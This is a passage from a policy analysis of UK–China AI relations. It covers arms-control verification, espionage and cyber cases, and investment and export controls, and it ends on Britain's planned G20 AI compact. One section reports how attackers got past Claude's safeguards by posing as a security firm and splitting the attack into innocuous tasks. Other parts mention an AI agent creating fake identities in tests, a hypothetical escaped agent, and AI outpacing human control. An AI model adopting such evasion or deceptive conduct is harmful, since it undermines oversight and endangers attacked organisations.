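Russia's invasion of Ukraine the following month is probably the main obstacle. A joint statement would require Britain and France to give Russia some standing as a responsible power while supporting Ukraine against it. Russia has also been the most hostile of the five to rules on military AI, and was the only one not to join the Call to Action in The Hague. The United States has become a less certain partner as well. It signed the first two REAIM texts but not the third, although the third did not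 mention nuclear weapons.

Agreement on a single sentence about the decision to fire therefore seems possible in principle, but unlikely while the war and current disputes continue. The broader Western wording would be harder to agree on because it would raise questions about early-warning systems, which every nuclear power keeps secret. Britain and China could repeat the Xi–Biden sentence between themselves without changing any policy. Doing so would give their AI dialogue its first result on security, but neither government has publicly proposed it. China seems to prioritise talks with Washington on such matters. According to RBC-Ukraine, American officials said in Geneva that Xi and Donald Trump had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week.

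### Why neither side can check a promise about software

Arms control has often relied on things that inspectors can count or measure, such as missile silos in satellite images and warhead containers. But the difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that attacks by itself may be a few lines of code. Both drones look the same from outside, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update after inspectors leave.

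Access to the code would help only a little. Inspectors would need to know that the copy they examined was the one in the weapon. They would also have to predict how the system would behave in untested conditions, which even its developers find difficult. A government that opened its targeting software to a rival would also show the rival how to defeat the software, for instance by painting a tank so that the software classifies it as a bus. Britain has a further reason to refuse, because it is building an AI defence partnership with the United States and could hardly show Chinese inspectors a system that contained American technology.

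States also carry out the existing legal check on new weapons themselves. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Britain and China, requires each state to review whether its own new weapons would be lawful. Mako finds that China reveals very little about its reviews, and that other major powers are not much more open about the autonomous weapons they are building.

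Jin Liang describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides might be safer if neither let machines choose targets, but each fears that the other will cheat, and neither wants to hold back alone. The fear also has a technical basis, because enemy jamming gives every army a reason to build weapons that work without an operator.

The nuclear promise is equally hard to verify, since no government will let foreigners watch how it would order a launch. But it depends less on trust, because leaders have a selfish reason to keep it whatever the other side does. They gain very little from handing the decision to a machine that might start a war by mistake, unless they fear that a surprise attack would kill everyone authorised to respond. With drones, by contrast, governments have an incentive to hand over control, because autonomy brings speed and resistance to jamming, which are an advantage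 in every battle.

Some modest steps do not require inspections. The two armed forces could explain to each other what their rules on human control mean in a particular case, such as the munition over a town. They could also keep mission records and agree on a channel for quickly reporting that a strike or collision was a malfunction. The other side might not believe the message, but it would have a reason to wait before firing back. The A Coruña text lists record-keeping and crisis communication among its voluntary measures. Britain has endorsed them there, but China would have to accept them in some other form.

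## Espionage and cyber attacks

No spying case or cyber attack is publicly known to have led to the cancellation of an AI meeting between Britain and China. But accusations against China have given Britain reasons to keep sensitive work out of the discussions and have made ministers wary of publicity about the talks. In most cases Britain has relied partly on secret intelligence, China has denied the accusations, and the public has been able to check very little.

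### Parliament's report of July 2023

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers that oversees the intelligence agencies, published its report on China on 13 July 2023. The committee's *ISC China Press Release* (2023) describes a "whole-of-state" approach, in which Chinese companies, universities and ordinary citizens may have to help with espionage, "willingly or unwillingly". The committee thought China's intelligence apparatus was almost certainly the largest in the world. It placed Britain just below China's top targets, partly because of Britain's close relationship with the United States.

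The committee also worried about legal ways of acquiring technology, such as investment, joint research and influence over the bodies that set technical standards. It feared a future in which China "steals blueprints, sets standards, and builds products". The two governments might negotiate common AI standards, but a committee member might see a Chinese proposal for one as part of the threat, even if a diplomat saw it as cooperation.

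The committee was nearly as critical of the British government, calling its resources for dealing with China "completely inadequate". The committee heard classified evidence, so readers of the public version cannot check many of its conclusions. China generally replies to such claims as its ambassador later did in London, by saying that British critics overstretch the concept of national security.

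Sunak (2023) welcomed the committee's findings in *Intelligence and Security Committee Report* and called China "an epoch-defining challenge to the international order". His government continued talking to China about AI. The Security Council debated AI five days after his statement, and the UK invited China to Bletchley Park in September.

### The parliamentary researcher case

Police arrested Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher, in March 2023. The arrests became public in September, as Sunak's government was deciding whom to invite to the summit. In April 2024 prosecutors charged both men under the Official Secrets Act 1911 with passing information useful to an enemy. Both denied the charges, and the case never went to trial.

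The main public evidence is three witness statements by Matthew Collins, a deputy national security adviser, which Keir Starmer's government released after the prosecution collapsed. According to Radio Royal, counter-terrorism police believed that information about internal Conservative politics had reached a Chinese intelligence handler known as "Alex". The Nightly's *Christopher Cash, Christopher Berry* quotes a reference to 34 reports, some about individual MPs. When the accusations first appeared, China's embassy in London called them a fabrication.

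Prosecutors dropped the case on 15 September 2025 because they did not think they could prove that China had been an "enemy". Parkinson (2025), the Director of Public Prosecutions, explained the decision in a letter to the chairs of four parliamentary committees. After a ruling in another spying case, prosecutors believed they had to prove that China had been an active or current threat to national security between December 2021 and February 2023. They first asked Collins about this in June 2024 and kept asking for more than a year. He was willing to describe large-scale Chinese espionage that harmed British interests, but not to say that China had been an active threat, because successive governments had declined to call it one.

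Public Law for Everyone's *No winners in the China espionage blame game* (2025) argues that the statements described the threat in such strong language that prosecutors must have read them in a "highly formalistic" way to find them insufficient. Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy was also surprised. In *Espionage cases and the Official Secrets Acts*, it took the view that the threats Collins described plainly added up to an active one. The committee found that he and the prosecutors had misunderstood each other. Collins thought his evidence had to be in line with government policy at the time, while prosecutors wanted him to testify about the facts.

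Opposition parties suggested that the government had let the case collapse in order to protect trade with China, according to Civil Service World's *Probe into China spy trial collapse finds ‘shambolic’ processes in government*. The committee found no evidence of this. It did find that the process was "beset by confusion and misaligned expectations", according to Wired-Gov's *China spy case* (2025).

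The suspicion about trade has little support, but diplomacy affected the case indirectly. British governments had called China a "challenge" rather than an enemy, presumably in part to leave room for engagement, and their chief witness would not go beyond that wording in court. Under the newer National Security Act 2023, prosecutors no longer have to prove that a foreign state is an enemy, but the committee warned that similar problems could still arise when the government has to give diplomatically sensitive evidence.

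### Hackers, recruiters and the embassy

On 25 March 2024 Oliver Dowden told the Commons that Chinese state-affiliated hackers were behind two campaigns. In the first, hackers broke into the Electoral Commission in 2021 and 2022 and had access to copies of the electoral registers, which contained the names and addresses of tens of millions of voters. In the second, in 2021, a group known as APT31 tried to gather information from the email accounts of MPs and peers, many of them prominent critics of China. Britain imposed sanctions on two people and a company in Wuhan.

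The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, judged it "highly likely" that a Chinese state-affiliated body was responsible for the first campaign and "almost certain" that APT31 was responsible for the second. It did not publish most of the evidence behind these judgements. American prosecutors released more detail the same day in an indictment of seven alleged members of the group. China's Foreign Ministry replied that it had examined the material Britain had sent it about APT31 and found the evidence inadequate. The two governments had evidently exchanged some technical information, but this did not resolve their dispute.

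Britain imposed sanctions on two more Chinese companies in December 2025. One of them, i-Soon, had attacked over 80 government and private computer systems around the world, the Ukrainian news site Novyny.LIVE reported. A Chinese spokesman accused Britain of "political manipulation under the pretext of cybersecurity" and said that China had protested in both capitals, according to Guo and Li's Global Times article *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (2026).

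In a warning to parliamentarians the month before, MI5 said China's Ministry of State Security was using the LinkedIn profiles of two head-hunters, Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen, to approach people with access to sensitive information. The Independent's *Starmer met Chinese premier at G20 amid Beijing trip rumours* reports that the agencies believed such recruiters often used cover companies. The profiles were public, but MI5 did not publish the intelligence linking them to the ministry. The Chinese embassy called the accusation a fabrication.

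China wanted to build a new embassy on a huge site near the Tower of London, close to the City and to important data cables, and critics feared that it would use the building as a base for espionage. The public evidence was mostly about the site's location and size, and showed that China would have an opportunity to spy, but not that it planned to. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, seemed to think the risk was manageable, since he pointed to the agency's "more than a century of experience" with foreign embassies. China argued that host countries have a duty to help other states build diplomatic premises, and it objected to the long delay.

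In December 2025 ministers postponed the decision on the embassy again, until the new year (Space War, 2025). They approved it in January 2026, shortly before Starmer flew to Beijing. *Starmer and Xi pledge "comprehensive strategic partnership" in Beijing talks* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) says the approval removed "a major sticking point" between the two countries.

### Attacks that use AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it called the first cyber espionage campaign carried out largely by AI, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude, Anthropic's own model, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a legitimate security company and by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless.

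Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Outsiders cannot easily judge the evidence, because Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical details that other security researchers could have used to check its attribution. Beijing usually responds to such accusations by saying that it opposes hacking and fights it under the law.

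Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done. The NCSC has since observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so decisions by Chinese developers could affect Britain's exposure to attackers with no links to China.

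The NCSC gave its main warning about China and AI on 3 November 2026, when its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure and was in the best position to do it. AI lets attackers find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, but Horne said it had not created new methods of attack. Novyny.LIVE reports that the NCSC also thinks China collects large amounts of data through cyber operations, partly to train its own AI models.

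Horne's warning about China is a judgement of intent and capacity, not a report of an attack. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of threats up to 2028, combines classified intelligence with research and information from industry, so outsiders can test only part of it. Horne had said in June that the NCSC had dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in a year, and believed that about 75% had links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The 75% figure covers all hostile states, including Russia and Iran.

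Chinese state media answered the November warning the same day. Guo and Li quote Xiao Xinguang, chief software architect at the Chinese security company Antiy, who said Western countries were the ones turning advanced AI into a weapon. Their article cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping America's National Security Agency deploy its Mythos model for offensive operations. Xiao thought it illogical for Western institutions to discover these capabilities first and then accuse China. His argument does not refute Horne's, because both sides could be preparing such attacks, but his example is serious.

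Three weeks later someone attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people. Staff detected the intrusion on 26 November and took many services offline, though payments continued (The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026)). Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity suggested the attackers had used AI tools.

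Responsibility for that attack has not been established. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that the government has named no suspect and has not said which agency concluded that the attackers used AI. International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the conclusion about AI is not a completed forensic finding. It also reports that in the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC had seen since September, AI gave attackers more speed and persistence at lower cost, but no abilities beyond those of ordinary hackers. The use of AI is therefore weak evidence of who carried out the attack. Horne's warning about China came in the same month, but the timing alone is not enough to link the warning to this attack.

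### What happened to the AI talks

The table sets the security cases beside the AI contacts that came next.

| Date | Security case | What followed on AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Intelligence and Security Committee report | Security Council debate, then the Bletchley Park invitation | Did not prevent contact |
| September 2023 | News of the researcher's arrest | China attended Bletchley Park but not the testing session | Raised the domestic price; may have contributed to the narrower role |
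| March 2024 | Attribution of two hacking campaigns | China took part in the Seoul summit in May | None visible |
| April 2024 to September 2025 | Prosecution of Cash and Berry | First bilateral AI dialogue, May 2025 | Did not prevent the meeting; may have discouraged publicity |
| November and December 2025 | MI5 alert and new sanctions | Starmer's visit, with no AI item | Unclear |
| January 2026 | Embassy approval | The same visit | Eased the visit, with no known gain for AI |
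| November 2026 | NCSC warning | Burnham's plan for a G20 agreement on AI | Too early to say |

The Bletchley Park summit is the only case in which allegations of spying or hacking may have narrowed cooperation, because Britain left China out of the testing agreement there. But Britain reserved that agreement for like-minded governments, so it would probably have excluded China even without the arrest.

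The first AI dialogue is better evidence that the two governments can keep AI separate from espionage disputes. Officials met in Beijing in May 2025 even though Cash and Berry were awaiting trial, the embassy application was undecided, and Britain had accused China of hacking its elections watchdog only 14 months earlier. No second round has been confirmed. The disputes of autumn 2025 could have delayed one, but Burnham's arrival, the break-up of the science department or lack of interest could explain the gap just as well.

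The effect on the domestic price, meaning the criticism ministers can expect for holding a meeting, is easier to see.

A month after the prosecution collapsed, the Foreign Office refused to publish all contact between officials. In November 2025, days after the MI5 alert, reporters asked Starmer whether he would visit China. He answered with a stock phrase, "co-operate where we can and challenge where we must", and would not confirm the trip. A minister who expects such questions has a reason to hold AI talks quietly, at a low level, or not at all.

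The last possibility is the hardest to study because there is no public record when an official decides not to propose a meeting. Accumulated distrust has probably done more than any single case to keep model testing off the agenda. Even if the spying ended, testing might stay off the agenda, since AISI would still depend on the trust of American companies.

### Whether to talk to a hostile state

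Opponents of talks argue that inviting China to summits rewards it for hacking British institutions and spying on MPs, and leaves it little reason to stop. The evidence for this is limited, and China's spying seems to depend on things other than whether talks take place. The hacking that Dowden described took place in 2021 and 2022, when the foreign ministers' Strategic Dialogue had been suspended for years. The dialogue resumed in February 2025, but the accusations continued, with an MI5 alert that November.

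A better argument against talks is that the Chinese state could learn what British participants say. If the Intelligence and Security Committee is right about China's whole-of-state approach, a Chinese scientist may have to report what he hears at a workshop even if he came in good faith. Calling the meeting Track 2 would not protect the British side. This matters much less if the participants discuss only what counts as an incident.

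China has a similar worry. The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, AISI works closely with American testers, and Chinese readers have been told that Anthropic is helping an American spy agency. A Chinese company that let AISI examine an unreleased model would have to wonder who else might learn the model's weaknesses.

Supporters of a channel reply that rivals need one more than friends do. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, because they distrusted each other and had nearly gone to war. Another reason for a channel is that AI may carry out an attack that no human directed. Guo and Li cite a Reuters report that, during AISI's tests, an AI agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems.

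Suppose an AI agent starts breaking into hospital booking systems in northern England, and the traffic comes from a data centre in China. The source could be a state operation, a criminal renting computing power, or an agent that escaped from a laboratory test. A British official calls a named contact in Beijing, gives the time and the network addresses, and asks for the machines to be shut down. If the traffic stops within the hour, the hospitals benefit regardless of who was responsible; otherwise, Britain has revealed only that it noticed the attack and where it seemed to come from. China could make the same call if an agent in a British test reached a Chinese network.

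A Chinese agency running the attack could shut down one set of machines and carry on from another, or use the call to learn how quickly Britain detects intrusions, so Britain should give a denial very little weight. But the request does not depend on believing a denial, because British engineers can check whether the traffic has stopped.

Such a channel would need people with the authority to act. They might come from China's Cyberspace Administration and Britain's Cabinet Office, since both took part in the 2025 AI dialogue. The two governments could also arrange the channel through the security dialogue they agreed to resume in January 2026.

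## Controls on research, investment and technology

Britain now screens many of the legal ways to acquire its technology that worried the Intelligence and Security Committee, and China restricts what data and technology may leave the country. A joint AI project therefore has to satisfy both countries' rules, neither of which was designed with AI safety research in mind.

### British investment screening

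The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, lets ministers examine deals that might harm national security and block them, attach conditions or order the buyer to sell. The *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations 2021* list 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, in which buyers must get approval before completing certain deals. The duty generally applies when a buyer would take more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes. The AI category covers work on systems that identify or track people, objects or events, and on AI for advanced robotics or cybersecurity.

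That duty covers stakes in organisations. Ministers can also "call in" (select for a full review) deals for assets, including software, algorithms and techniques. A university can therefore come under the Act by licensing an invention.

Ministers plan to narrow the AI category. Some respondents to a 2025 consultation on a new draft complained that it would still cover routine business, according to the UK government's consultation response of March 2026. The government agreed to focus on organisations that create or modify AI systems and to leave out most of those that only use them.

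Testing was harder to deal with. Respondents suggested covering only sensitive work, such as safety and security tests of frontier models, or technical testing that a company provides as a service. The government promised to reconsider which kinds of testing bear directly on national security. If it follows the suggestion, a Chinese investor would need approval to buy a large stake in a British company that tests frontier models, but not in one that tests its own customer-service chatbot. The existing rules apply until new legislation takes effect (UK government, *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, 2026).

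### Controls on knowledge and people

British export controls cover technical information as well as goods, so emailing a controlled design to Beijing can require a licence. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt, but unpublished work with a practical aim may not be. Since 2022 Britain has also been able to require a licence for items not on its control lists if they are for military use in China.

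Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), Chinese citizens need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can come to Britain for advanced study or research in sensitive subjects, including parts of computer science and AI. The same rule applies to citizens of most countries outside a group of allies and partners. Officials assess the applicant and the proposed research. A scientist who joins by video from Beijing does not need a certificate, but export controls still apply to what British colleagues send or show her.

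Universities can ask the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team about a foreign partner. According to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance* for universities, neither this team nor the Investment Security Unit, which runs the screening system, can require academics to submit a voluntary notification of a deal. But ministers can call in a deal that nobody notified, so a university that does not notify risks a review after the work has begun.

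### The Manchester licence

On 20 July 2022 ministers used the Act to block a deal for the first time, stopping the University of Manchester from licensing its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensors to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The sensors have a small processor at each pixel, so they can analyse a scene without first sending the whole image to a separate computer. Taylor Wessing's *NSIA bites* (2022) says the technology could enable a new generation of autonomous robots. Silicon UK's *UK Blocks China Licensing Sensor Tech From Manchester University* (2022) reports that the Chinese company described its business as producing realistic images, animation and virtual reality for building projects.

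The licence would have let the company develop, manufacture and sell products using the university's intellectual property. Notification was not mandatory because the deal was for an asset, but Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) reports that the Investment Security Unit received a voluntary notification.

The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) briefly gives the business secretary's reasons. The technology had both civil and military uses, someone could use it to build capabilities that might threaten national security, and the risk would arise once the company received it. The notice contains no allegation that the company had military links or planned to misuse the sensors. It does not show whether ministers had intelligence about this company or would have refused any Chinese buyer.

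Ministers changed the order in January 2023 but still barred the Chinese company from obtaining the technology. The change clarified the university's obligations towards its employees and allowed it to share the technology in some circumstances with the minister's agreement, according to the UK government's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023).

The order matters for AI because the published reasoning would apply to much of computer science. For example, software that helps a delivery robot avoid pedestrians could also help a military robot navigate. Ministers have not applied the reasoning that widely, but the notice gives universities little guidance on where they would stop.

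### Huawei and the 5G networks

Britain gave a more detailed public explanation for its decision to remove Huawei. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government barred "high risk" suppliers from the sensitive core of 5G networks and limited them to 35% of the access network, which connects phones to masts. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it could manage the remaining risk.

In May 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from products built on American semiconductor technology. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to reorganise its supply chain around alternatives that British experts did not trust enough. On 14 July ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered all Huawei equipment removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks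 by 2027* (2020). The government attributed the change to the effect of American sanctions on the equipment, not to new evidence that Huawei had spied.

Ministers announced the decision on Huawei before they had the legal power to enforce it. Parliament granted that power in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, and in October 2022 the government sent legally binding directions to 35 network operators. It also extended the deadline for some of them to remove Huawei from the network core, from January to 31 December 2023, because a rushed removal could have caused outages (the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued*).

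BT missed even the later date, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024). The public cannot easily check the other operators' progress. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reports on it to ministers, but said in a response to a freedom of information request (2026) that it held no list of breaches by company.

The Canary (2020) reported that Oliver Dowden, then digital secretary, expected the restrictions to delay the 5G roll-out by two to three years and add up to £2 billion to its cost. According to WorldECR (2020), a Chinese spokeswoman accused Britain of "politicizing commercial and technological issues at all costs" and said Chinese investment there faced greater threats.

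The Huawei case is a warning for AI cooperation because American sanctions changed Britain's assessment of the company even though it had done nothing new. Like Huawei, Chinese AI developers depend on chips that the United States restricts. If British and Chinese laboratories built a shared testing system on Chinese hardware, another round of American sanctions could lead British officials to withdraw.

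### DeepSeek on official devices

Britain has been more relaxed about Chinese AI models. In early 2025 ministers warned people about the data risks of using DeepSeek but did not ban it, although Italy's privacy regulator had blocked the app (Claims Journal's *UK Warns DeepSeek Users of Data Risks But Won’t Ban It Yet* (2025)). The Cabinet Office minister Abena Oppong-Asare (2025), asked that February about banning it from government devices, said officials should use only "corporately assured" AI tools for government information.

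Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament in June 2026 that ministers and officials could not use consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek or Grok for official business unless their department had approved them. This rule does not single out China, but the Department for Work and Pensions had already gone further in May 2025, when it relaxed its general ban on public AI tools but told staff not to open DeepSeek on its devices. It was apparently the first department to name the Chinese model in this way, according to Trendall (2025), in *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools*.

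The American government took a harder line in October 2026, when it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek and outside services that use it (The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*). DeepSeek's app sends users' text to the company, but the downloaded model can run on a user's own computer without sending the company anything. The British restrictions apply to official work and devices, so they do not stop a university from downloading the model for research, as AISI has done.

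### The argument over national security

In May 2025, Ambassador Zheng complained that British critics were overstretching the concept of national security, and invited Britain to send a senior delegation to that summer's AI conference in Shanghai (Xing, 2025, *Envoy calls for deeper sci-tech bonds with UK*). The complaint is a standard one, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman used almost the same words about the US order on DeepSeek (Yeni Şafak, *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian networks over security risks*).

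Britain replies that the vast majority of investment poses no threat, and that a buyer's nationality is only one of several factors. The figures partly support both sides. In the year to March 2026, Chinese buyers accounted for 1% to 2% of the notifications that the government accepted but 30% of the 60 deals it called in, according to Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm. Between the Act taking effect and June 2026, ministers blocked five deals outright, all involving buyers from China or Hong Kong, according to Mondaq's *UK Blocks Acquisition Of Communications Business On National Security Grounds* (2026). The fifth deal was for a British supplier of communications systems to the emergency services.

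Reviews do not usually end in refusal. Chinese buyers were involved in 32% of the 44 deals that ministers cleared after a full review that year, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). That is close to their share of the deals called in. Katten (2026) reports that eight of the year's nine final orders let the deal go ahead with conditions.

A Chinese buyer is much more likely than other buyers to face a review, but will probably pass it. This pattern could reflect careful screening, since Chinese companies may be bidding for more sensitive businesses, or it could reflect prejudice. Ministers could answer the complaint of prejudice better if they published more than a few lines about each blocked deal, though this might reveal what they know about the buyer.

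### Chinese rules on data, technology and secrets

The breadth of China's own rules on sending data abroad weakens its complaint. An organisation must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before it exports "important data", a category that covers data whose leak could harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Large transfers of personal information also need an assessment. In March 2024 the regulator relaxed the rules by exempting data from academic cooperation that contains neither personal information nor important data. It also said that organisations need to treat data as important only if the authorities have told them or announced that it is.

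China also keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business, China added several AI technologies to those requiring a licence, including some for speech recognition and personalised recommendations. Developers of open-weight models have already published the weights, but they could still need a licence to export unpublished training methods.

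The effects of the revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, are harder to predict. The older law concentrated on state secrets and intelligence, while the new one also covers other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", without defining those interests. A Chinese scientist who shares an unpublished safety test with a foreigner probably has nothing to fear, but she cannot check this against a clear rule.

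### A joint test of a Chinese model

Suppose a group at a British university wants to find out how much a Chinese open-weight model could help an attacker break into computer networks. It hopes to work with a laboratory in Beijing, which knows the model better and can write prompts in Chinese. Both teams can download the model, so they can start without anyone's permission.

If a British group invites a Beijing researcher for six months to work on a project about cyber attacks, she needs an ATAS certificate and must describe the research in her application. Because of the subject, officials may refuse or take a long time. She does not need the certificate if she stays at home and the teams meet online. British researchers travelling to Beijing need no British certificate, but their university will probably discuss China's counter-espionage law with them and advise them to leave their usual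 laptops behind.

The teams write their own questions and run them on simulated networks, so their data contains no personal information. The Beijing laboratory can probably send its data to Britain under the academic exemption from China's data-export rules. It would lose that exemption if it added real conversations between the model and Chinese users, or records of attacks on a Chinese power company.

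The British group has written software that gets the best performance from the model by breaking an attack into steps and correcting the model's mistakes. The software is unpublished and has an obvious practical use, so the group cannot safely rely on the exemptions for public information and basic science. The group has to check whether the software is on the control lists and whether the Beijing laboratory does military work. If the contract gives the laboratory a right to use the software, ministers could call in that agreement as they did the Manchester licence.

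If a British team and a Beijing team tested an AI model together, a general score would cause little trouble once both had published it. But the model might find a previously unknown flaw in real software. Chinese rules from 2021 bar the Beijing team from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreigners other than the product's supplier. The British team could tell the supplier, but might hesitate to tell its Chinese partner because of British fears about state hackers.

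The project would probably stop at the methods, perhaps without a formal refusal. The university's compliance office would see that the work might need an export licence, involved a sensitive partner and could face a ministerial review, and would suggest a different project. The Beijing laboratory might reach the same decision for its own reasons. Both teams could still test the model separately and compare published scores.

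If the teams instead chose a harmless subject, such as how well the model answers school physics questions in English and Chinese, they could publish their software and then share it freely. The visiting researcher might still need an ATAS certificate, because the requirement depends partly on her field, but there would be little reason to refuse it.

### Joint publications

British and Chinese researchers wrote many AI papers together before most of these controls took effect. Stanford University's AI Index for 2022 ranked the UK and China second among all pairs of countries for joint AI publications between 2010 and 2021. The United States and China were first, with 2.7 times as many.

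These figures end just before the National Security and Investment Act came into force, so they cannot show its effect. A later fall could also have other causes, because the pandemic interrupted travel and China's universities were becoming stronger. A better test would compare British–Chinese papers in subjects that do and do not require an ATAS certificate, before and after Britain extended the scheme to visiting researchers in 2021. That comparison would still miss some of the effect, because researchers can drop the most sensitive part of a project and publish a paper on the rest.

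## Britain's G20 presidency and the proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 from the United States in December 2026 and will host the group's leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Andy Burnham wants them to agree there on a Manchester Compact on AI safety. China belongs to the G20, so Britain does not have to decide whether to invite it, as it had to before the Bletchley Park summit. But the group works by consensus, so either China or the United States could block the text.

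### From the UN speech to the four principles

Burnham took his honest-broker offer to the UN General Assembly in September. On the way there he told reporters that Britain had "decent relations" with China and India, according to Eastern Eye's *Burnham eyes UK leadership on AI ahead of first Trump meeting*. In his speech on 22 September he promised to make AI central to the G20 presidency and to work towards a single set of global principles and standards.

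Burnham said little about their content. He said they should ensure "the transparency and access we need" and make AI development safe (*PM speech at UNGA*, 2026). Part of that access was for Britain itself, as British officials had told AI leaders that they expected full visibility of new frontier models (Otago Daily Times, *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*).

Burnham became more specific on 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other parliamentary committees. 10 Downing Street sets out his four principles, which it calls guardrails:

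- **Human control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- **Shared benefits:** AI is a force for good in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

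Burnham supported them by reading the MPs parts of a letter from AISI. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Its main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI also saw "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

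AISI has tested many of the leading models, so its opinion carries weight. But Burnham had asked it to set out its most serious concerns in time for the hearing, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr. Its report summarised a Politico article that relied heavily on anonymous sources. One of those sources said the cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had convinced him that the matter was now serious. Another said he and his team had worked on the four principles over the weekend before he presented them.

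The plan to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency predates the four principles. Liz Kendall, technology secretary until the summer, told Politico that the government had discussed the idea before Burnham took office. Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs Parliament's cross-party group on AI, thinks the principles still need a great deal of work.

### The timetable and the technical standards

The main dates are these:

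- **Before the Miami summit:** AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion.
- **December 2026:** Burnham formally takes over the presidency from Donald Trump in Miami, where British officials plan to promote the four principles in private.
- **December or January, then March 2027:** the leaders' personal negotiators, known as sherpas, hold their first meetings.
- **June 2027:** Switzerland hosts the next global AI summit in Geneva.
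- **November 2027:** G20 leaders meet in Manchester.

Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, told Politico that the meetings up to March usually settle what leaders will try to agree on. If he is right, Britain needs to know China's main objections by the spring. The Miami summit will probably not help much, because officials expect no separate session on technology and think the war in Ukraine will dominate. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, but he does not seem to have proposed an earlier date.

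Some British officials think of the work in two stages. The first would produce technical standards that AI companies could largely enforce themselves. The second would be a formal global agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, expects something short of full standards, which he thinks would take years to develop.

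The first stage is more realistic, but it fits badly with the third principle. A standard might specify how to test whether a model deceives its examiners. If the developer runs the test and reports the result, the standard makes results easier to compare but does not provide independent verification.

### Control, transparency and benefits: what China could accept

China has supported G20 texts on AI before. In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) examined 71 G20 documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024, including the non-binding G20 AI Principles of 2019, and found that none describes AI as a race or rivalry. Turobov concludes that the G20 has deliberately kept AI governance separate from other rivalries. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since governments writing a text by consensus usually leave out language that accuses one of them.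 The documents do show that China does not object in principle to discussing AI in the G20.

China would probably find human control the easiest of the four to accept. Its Global AI Governance Initiative already calls for it. On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

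A rule that addressed AISI's concern would have to go further. When AI systems do most of the design work, it might require a named person to approve the training of each new model and require the developer to be able to stop the process. Chinese scientists signed a statement setting out a red line of this kind in Beijing in 2024, but their government has not endorsed it. The Chinese government might welcome a rule that slowed the leading American laboratories, or reject it because it would also stop Chinese laboratories from catching up.

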